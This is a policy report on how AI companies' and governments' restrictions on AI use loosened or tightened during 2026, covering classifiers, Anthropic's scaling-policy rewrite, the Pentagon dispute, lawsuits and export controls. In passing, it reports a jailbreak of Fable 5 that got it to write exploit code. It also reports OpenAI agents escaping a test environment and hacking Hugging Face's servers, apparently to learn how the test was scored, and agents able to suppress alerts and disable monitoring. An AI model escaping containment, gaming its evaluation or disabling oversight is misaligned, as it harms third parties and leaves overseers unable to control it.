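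Users can report a mistaken block only if they know about it. Anthropic tells users when Fable 5's classifiers have caused Opus to answer instead, but it hid some of the model's other safeguards at first and made them visible after complaints. Users who aren't told why they got a worse answer may blame the model or their own question. If a company starts to announce a safeguard it used to hide, reported blocks will rise even though it has restricted nothing new.

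All the block rates come from Anthropic, so they don't show whether OpenAI's or Google's users met fewer refusals over the same months.

### Trusted access to what stayed blocked

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. Individuals can qualify for reduced safeguards by proving who they are, but Axios reported in June that only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners got unrestricted access. Anthropic began more narrowly in April with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 recipients, according to a report on longform.social. By early June, Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

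Access then narrowed for a while. After the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some American organizations. On 1 September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to organizations in the United States, though Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to foreign ones. A foreign security team that had joined Glasswing might have been unable to use the newest model in the same months that ordinary users had fewer requests blocked.

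Anthropic now runs two application programs besides Glasswing.

| Program | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Security teams working on systems they are authorized to protect | Advanced cybersecurity work on Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Professionals in life sciences research and development | Biology research on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with all other safeguards in place |

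In August the cybersecurity program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, but by November security teams could also apply for Mythos. Access for biologists took longer. In June Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers to Mythos within weeks, but by 1 September it had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government. The delay fits the company's view that a mistake in biology could be catastrophic. For most of the summer, biologists doing legitimate work could get around the block on the newest models only by using an older one.

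Besides vetting users, developers can widen access by building a model into a product that limits how customers can use it. Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers never talk to the model. They receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is helping makers of other security products build Mythos into their tools in the same way.

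This arrangement lets many more organizations benefit from a restricted model without anyone having to judge each one's intentions. But a list of unpatched flaws is also useful to attackers. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, so its safety depends partly on whether Anthropic can tell when someone uploads code they don't own.

### Which view the record fits

The loosened limits on vulnerability discovery are the best evidence that the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moves. In June the US government suspended Fable 5 after researchers got it to find software flaws, and by September anyone could use the stronger Fable 5.1 to find them. In the meantime Anthropic had reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and had released Opus 5, which was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but far worse at exploiting them. Anthropic therefore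 allowed vulnerability discovery, which ordinary models could already do, and kept blocking exploitation, where its best model was far ahead.

The company also proposes to judge jailbreaks this way. On the scale it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a jailbreak counts as less severe if weaker models or other existing tools offer the same capability. If Anthropic applies that reasoning to its classifiers, its restrictions should loosen as other models gain the same capabilities.

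The relaxation view explains the change less well. When Anthropic allowed vulnerability discovery in September, it argued that the work was useful for defense, not that defenders had finished preparing, although it describes Glasswing as a period for defenders to fix their software first.

The moving-boundary view fits restrictions on exploits less well. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Within about two months, a model from the cheaper Opus line had overtaken September's most restricted model. Yet in November, security teams still had to apply to use either model for advanced cybersecurity work. Opus 5 had also launched with stricter limits than Opus 4.8 on a few cybersecurity tasks, because it was better at them. So far, Anthropic has extended its restrictions on exploits to cheaper models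 as they became more capable. This is consistent with restricting everything above a fixed level of danger, but it doesn't rule out the moving-boundary view, which predicts loosening only once rivals catch up. The benchmark can't show whether they have, because each company's models were tested on different tasks.

Biology safeguards seem even more closely tied to a fixed level of capability. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had passed only the first, so it kept the same biology safeguards as before. Neither threshold depends on what other companies' models can do, although Anthropic also justified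 the safeguards by arguing that Fable 5 offered help that people could not find elsewhere.

Biology blocks fell from 100 to 9 mostly because Anthropic stopped blocking questions that it never considered dangerous, so the fall overstates how much the restriction has loosened. A virologist without trusted access still faces tighter restrictions on the newest models than she did on those of the spring. She can't use Fable 5.2 for most of her research, whereas before June the classifiers on Anthropic's public models blocked only requests related to weapons. The danger that prompted the restriction hasn't passed, so this isn't yet evidence that restrictions stay in place after they're no longer needed.

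## AI companies: what pushes them to loosen or tighten

A more accurate classifier can satisfy people who complain about over-blocking, but other pressures concern uses that some people want and others want banned. Rivals, the military, courts and users have all pushed AI companies to change their rules, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Competition and the promise to delay

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out when the company will hold back a model because of catastrophic risk. Doing so is the broadest restriction a company can impose, since nobody outside can then use the model at all. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 versions. In the new version, a "highly capable" model is roughly one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security.

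| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place | Use temporary measures; if those fall short, withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of models at least as capable until security is adequate | No general promise to pause |
| A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | No promise to delay |
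| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | As in the first row | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | As in the first row | Delay until Anthropic matches their safeguards |

Both versions of the policy let Anthropic go ahead if a rival was reckless, but under the old one it had to invoke an exception. The new version requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that all of them are safe. Neither is likely while several companies are close together.

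Anthropic had already widened the exception before 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, notes that the 2023 policy allowed it only in an "extreme emergency". The next version allowed it whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

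Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives two further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from state-backed hackers, once the models reached a certain threshold. Its leaders thought this might well happen within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. The prospect of a pause also gave the company a reason to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold.

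Karnofsky's other reason is that he expects a long period in which models are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models added little risk of chemical or biological attacks. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused while the evidence was this unclear would have trouble persuading others to pause, and might seem to be raising a false alarm.

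Critics answer that the promise was useful because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Williams and Freund think a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report in which Anthropic admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model will attract much less attention. They also argue that if the problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They nevertheless came to see the rewrite more favorably, partly because it requires regular public risk reports, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

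Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The dispute is partly about what Anthropic had promised. METR, which evaluates AI models, helped design such policies in 2023 and described them as commitments to delay a model "if needed". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* finds it strange to read this as a promise that lapses when others don't delay, but METR recommended an exception for almost exactly that case in the same text. Anthropic's promise was always conditional, though Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it was binding.

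Anthropic has since moved slightly back toward its old promise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. This is still weaker than the old promise, since a company is free to pause without a policy.

The policy rewrite did not immediately loosen any restrictions for people who use Claude. Anthropic promised to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before, whatever its rivals did, and in June it launched Fable 5 with nearly all of biology blocked. Karnofsky believes those classifiers would be easier to jailbreak if the old policy had never existed, because it gave many teams a shared goal. If he is right, Anthropic kept a safeguard that the old policy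 helped produce, even though it weakened the policy itself.

A company can hold back a model despite competition. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). By mid-November OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. When new models arrive this often, skipping one sets a company back far less than the long pause that worried Karnofsky.

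### Military customers

OpenAI and Google loosened their rules on military use before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google's executives defended the change by citing global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

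Neither company had shown that military AI had become safer, but the changes fit the idea that restrictions cost companies revenue, and cost them more when a customer with a very large budget wants what they forbid. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Anthropic won its Pentagon contract while keeping its own limits on how Claude could be used, and for some time Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, with no restrictions from the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and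 fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026, three days after Anthropic weakened its promise to delay models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with it. He allowed six months for another supplier to take over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the government normally reserves this kind of designation for foreign adversaries.

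The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, which he made under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and also blocked Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

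In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

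So far, the Pentagon has failed to change Anthropic's rules but has been able to replace Anthropic. Invezz's *Anthropic to challenge Pentagon supply-chain risk designation in court* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement during the dispute. If other suppliers allow a use that Anthropic forbids, Anthropic's refusal mainly affects its own revenue. The refusal could still delay the Pentagon, because staff had come to rely on Claude and a new supplier has to match it.

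Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons may not last as long as its exception for domestic surveillance. The company argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and better models could remove that objection. It opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and better models would only make that surveillance more effective.

The dispute also shows that a government can push a company to both loosen and tighten its restrictions within a few months. In March the Pentagon formally penalized Anthropic for restricting its models too much, and in June another part of the government suspended two of them as too dangerous. These demands are compatible if officials want fewer limits on their own use and more on everyone else's.

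### Liability

Lawsuits over harm to children have mostly led AI companies to tighten their rules. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and that November the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

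Neither company waited for a verdict. A lawsuit creates bad publicity at once, and lawyers can search a company's internal messages for signs that it knew of a danger. The threat of a lawsuit also mainly pushes companies to tighten restrictions, because someone harmed by a chatbot's answer may have a legal claim, while someone harmed by its refusal to answer rarely will. Critics see a similar asymmetry in drug regulation.

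California's suit against OpenAI concerns a different kind of harm, one that no user asked for. After escaping from a supposedly isolated test environment, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

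California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and calls its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. He described the Hugging Face hack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) and as "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

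OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also cited its published technical reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that ignore instructions. If the problem is common to the industry, a victory for California would also put pressure on OpenAI's competitors.

That pressure would first affect how companies test and supervise their own agents, and it might not change what customers are allowed to ask. It could make customers' access somewhat easier to defend, since a company that can contain an agent has less need to forbid risky tasks. But if a court finds that developing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is itself a public nuisance, companies will have a reason to delay models, which would partly offset the loss of promises like Anthropic's.

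Bonta's suit could lead AI companies to publish less, because the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October admission that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders would then find it harder to judge whether a restriction is still needed. A court could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that disclose promptly.

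### Adult content and teenagers

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that adults who verified their age would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica from that December. In September 2026, after repeated delays, OpenAI had postponed the change indefinitely without ruling it out, and the existing limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian article.

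Rules for younger users changed much faster. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. The teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Parents with linked accounts receive alerts in a few high-risk situations but can't read the conversations.

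Critics thought this was too little. A day later, *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) judged from early impressions that it was unlikely to help much. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). As with Australia's age limit, weak results led to demands for stricter rules.

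In principle, age checks should let a company tighten rules for teenagers and loosen them for adults at the same time. But mistaking a teenager for an adult is much more serious than the reverse, because the teenager gets erotica and his parents may sue, while an adult mistaken for a teenager is annoyed and can prove her age.

Even an accurate age check would let many minors through. Suppose 20 million people try to turn on an adult mode, 5% of them are under 18, and the check catches 95% of those. That leaves 50,000 minors with access. Catching 99% would still leave 10,000. OpenAI had made its adult mode conditional on keeping minors out, so this may be why it stalled, though the company may also have had other reasons.

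Elgan instead thinks the teen version proves that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to for adults. But some of the teen version's limits would be patronizing for adults. A novelist may want a violent scene, and a nurse may need to ask bluntly about eating disorders. His argument is stronger for features that encourage emotional dependence, which can hurt adults too.

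### Whether others follow a company that loosens

A company that drops a rule can take customers from competitors that keep it, but this doesn't force them to follow. OpenAI and Google loosened their military rules, but Anthropic kept its two exceptions even when the government punished it. The evidence that companies imitate each other is weaker for sexual content. Elon Musk's xAI introduced a flirtatious companion with a sexual mode in July 2025. OpenAI announced its own plans for sexual content three months later, but still hadn't carried them out more than a year after xAI's launch.

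Suppose a rival drops a rule, and keeping the same rule now costs a company $400 million a year in lost sales. If dropping it would bring a 10% yearly chance of a scandal costing $3 billion, the expected loss is $300 million a year, so the company gains by dropping the rule too. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $600 million, and the company should keep the rule.

The first company to loosen also helps the others judge how likely a scandal is. They will lower their estimates if a year passes without one, and may then loosen together, but they will be glad they waited if one comes quickly. In January 2026 people used xAI's Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, and xAI had to restrict the tool after an international outcry. This probably made sexual content look riskier to every other company, including OpenAI, even though it had planned something much tamer.

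Promises to delay models are harder to judge. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's rewrite to justify weakening theirs without offering more transparency in return. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is mild evidence against a general collapse of such promises, though a company can withhold one model without committing to anything about the next.

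Refusing a customer has an uncertain payoff. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it made that claim while suing, which gave it a reason to choose a high figure. Microsoft concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defense, according to Invezz, which limited the damage. Some people also rewarded the refusal, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store soon after the dispute became public. Downloads are a poor measure of lasting revenue, though, and there is no good estimate of how many customers stayed because of Anthropic's position. A refusal seems most likely to pay off when the public cares about the issue and no single customer provides much of the company's income.

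### Speed and reversibility

The pressures also differ in how quickly they act and how easily a company can undo the result. The ratings in the table are rough because most rest on only one or two cases.

| Pressure | Usual direction | Speed | Ease of reversing the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Looser promises to delay models | About a year of internal debate before Anthropic's rewrite | Easy to rewrite, but costly unless rivals also tighten |
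| Military customers | Looser military rules | Months of negotiation, then penalties within days | Hard once a large contract depends on the wider use |
| Lawsuits over minors | Tighter | One month to just over a year after a suit | Hard while similar suits are possible |
| Adults who want sexual content | Looser | No result at OpenAI after almost a year | Easy, since a company can switch the feature off |
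| Parents and child safety groups | Tighter | Months | Hard, since few people would defend the change |

More than any other pressure on AI companies, liability makes safeguards hard to remove once they are added. A company that never had a safeguard can argue that nobody knew it was necessary. If a company removes one, a future plaintiff can use the earlier safeguard as evidence that the company understood the danger and could have prevented the harm. Its lawyers may therefore advise keeping a safeguard that its engineers consider useless. A recognized industry standard would make removal safer, because the company could show that its competitors and outside experts no longer thought the safeguard was needed.

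## Governments: whether emergency controls on AI leave something behind

Governments can impose restrictions faster than lawsuits can. In June 2026, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models for all their users, and the government lifted the order 18 days later. Few other AI controls have both begun and ended, so this case is the best available test of Higgs's ratchet, the idea that part of what a government does in an emergency outlasts the emergency.

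### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

Before the emergency, the government tested AI models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic had worked with officials for nearly two years on testing models before release. On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

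By then, Anthropic's April warning about Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed officials, and some wanted to go further. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the FDA approves drugs. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. According to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives.

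On 2 June, Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

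Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. It turned them off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained on 30 June. Its other models kept working.

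This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials wanted to block Americans' access too and chose export controls as a convenient tool (quoted in Stokel-Walker (2026), *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). He may be right, but the same events would have followed if officials hadn't known what Anthropic would have to do to comply.

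The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same work.

These results are good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that the bypass couldn't help attackers, because the flaws were simple and, according to Anthropic, already known. A skilled attacker might have used the same method on harder software, where Fable 5's extra ability would have mattered. Anthropic thinks the method unlocked only routine defensive work that the company had blocked as a precaution. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have had to judge the dispute mostly from the company's account.

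### How the controls ended

On 15 June about 100 cybersecurity professionals published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and the head of the security company Sophos. They had a professional interest in good tools, but defenders did lose useful ones. Stokel-Walker notes that Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which it then fixed.

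*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it in a letter. There were more than 100 of these partners (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026)). About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier that month (Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026)). On 30 June the government removed the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for everyone the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to American organizations the government had approved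 (AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026)).

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. It isn't known which of these steps the government required. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

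OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June but began with about 20 approved partners (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, and the model became public the next day.

### The residue in December

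The table compares four restrictions before, during and after the emergency. Fable 5 didn't exist in May, so the baseline for its classifier is the launch on 9 June.

| Restriction | Before | At the peak in June | July onward | By December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Voluntary agreements with several companies | Voluntary order; export controls on two models already released | Approval for GPT-5.6, then a 30-day review framework from August | Not eased |
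| Access to Mythos | About 50 recipients of Mythos Preview in the spring | Nobody could use Mythos 5; some testers kept Preview | More than 100 American organizations | Mostly eased, but only for vetted users |
| Fable's cybersecurity classifier | Wide safety margin at launch | Model switched off | Stricter than at launch | Eased |
| Limit on GPT-5.6 Sol | None | About 20 approved partners | Public from 9 July | Gone |

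The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol lasted 13 days and had no noticeable effect on users afterward. The stricter classifier lasted about two months, and by September Anthropic's newer safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's safeguards did at launch.

Access to Mythos returned more slowly, and foreign defenders waited longest. Even after applications for Mythos 5.2 opened in November, companies doing ordinary software work could not get it. At the end of the month, Anthropic opened the model to vetted security teams in the American public sector through a government version of Amazon's cloud service (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). The vetting isn't left over from June, because Anthropic had been choosing who could use Mythos since April.

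Government review before release is the main thing that remained. How much of it can be attributed to the emergency depends on when the emergency began. If it began with the directive of 12 June, most of the review framework would have existed anyway, because the order of 2 June had already given officials 60 days to design one. If it began with Anthropic's warning in April, nearly all of the framework came afterward. Government testing was already becoming more common, so some kind of formal review might have followed in time without an emergency. But that trend alone seems less likely to have led a company to wait for the president's staff to approve a launch.

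The directive may also have had a lasting effect on other companies. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which employees and contractors were foreign nationals, and to check whether any internal tool could pass their requests to a restricted model. A company that builds a system for these checks can keep it at little cost after the order ends. If AI developers do the same, the next such order could be much narrower, because they would no longer have to shut out everyone. It would also be easier for the government to impose, since American customers would have no reason to complain.

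### Whether review is still voluntary

The White House finished the framework by 1 August and described it to selected companies three days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

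Critics on both the left and the right think the program is voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion and adds that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company must do to win approval. Officials have encouraged this view. When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

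According to an article on Just Security, a law and policy site, the administration could not lawfully require companies to get permission unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one, and courts would probably block any attempt quickly. That is a good reason to doubt that a formal license would survive, but it is less reassuring about informal pressure, because a company that follows a request has nothing to challenge in court. The directive did rest on a legal power, but it ended before judges had much chance to examine it.

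OpenAI's case is only one piece of evidence, and a company might agree to a two-week delay for its own reasons. The two companies most affected disagree about whether to keep some of these emergency controls. OpenAI has said it opposes making government previews permanent (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*). Anthropic objected to the June directive but thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

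A full 30-day review would fill 43% of the 69 days between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It would delay a release by less than 30 days if the company ran its own tests at the same time, which seems likely. But the rule limiting employees' access could slow those tests and keep developers from using the new model in their research.

The framework's scope partly fits the moving-boundary view. A model that is state-of-the-art today won't be in a year, so it could drop out of the program without anyone repealing a rule. But if the National Security Agency sets the order's threshold for hacking ability at a fixed level, more models will exceed it every year, and the review will spread from the frontier to ordinary products.

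Excluding open models from the framework makes little sense if the only aim is to prevent misuse, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Officials may have thought they couldn't control them anyway, or may have wanted American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Either way, the exclusion limits how much the framework can restrict, because a 30-day hold on a closed model will mostly inconvenience its owner if an open model with similar abilities is released.

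Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the White House decided not to publish the framework (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right asked for its release in September. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the unanswered questions. Officials had also told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Secrecy probably makes the review more durable. Companies in the program have little reason to offend the officials who judge their models, and people outside it can't point to a particular rule that has become useless.

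### Reversals on chip exports

Controls on AI chips have changed direction more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, and in July it said it would allow sales again. In December, as Lawfare discussed in a podcast, it decided to let Nvidia export the more powerful H200 too. The executive branch made each change without a new law, which helps explain why they came so quickly. But the broader system of chip controls stayed in place throughout. Officials lifted particular restrictions but gave up almost none of their power to impose them, much as they did with Fable 5.

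### Laws in Europe and the American states

Legislators have acted more slowly than the White House, and most of their recent laws regulate AI developers rather than users. These laws require developers to publish documents, report accidents or pay for audits, without adding limits on their customers. Other laws limit what users can get from an AI model. Counts of AI laws include both kinds, but only the second kind restricts AI use.

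The European Union both loosened and tightened its restrictions on AI in 2026. Its amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, gave companies more time to meet demanding obligations for high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants. These obligations mainly concern testing, documentation and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The same law also banned fake nude images, a use of AI that almost nobody would defend, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

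California, New York and Illinois have mostly added duties for developers.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Direct limits on users |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
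| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |

The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), except those on audits, which come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, compared with up to 7% for breaking the EU's ban on fake nudes. The fine alone is unlikely to change what a large developer allows.

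These duties could still affect users indirectly. A company that has published a safety framework will find it more embarrassing, and perhaps legally riskier, to drop a safeguard described in it. Incident reports can also alarm legislators enough to pass a stricter law. But reports and audits might show that a safeguard prevents very little, which would help a company justify removing it. Most of these duties are too new to show whether they will tighten or loosen restrictions on users.

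The federal government has tried to slow state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump issued an order aimed at state AI laws, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state laws. Yet state lawmakers from both parties told Axios' *AI+ Government* that they had no plans to stop passing AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so state requirements will probably keep accumulating unless Congress or the courts intervene.

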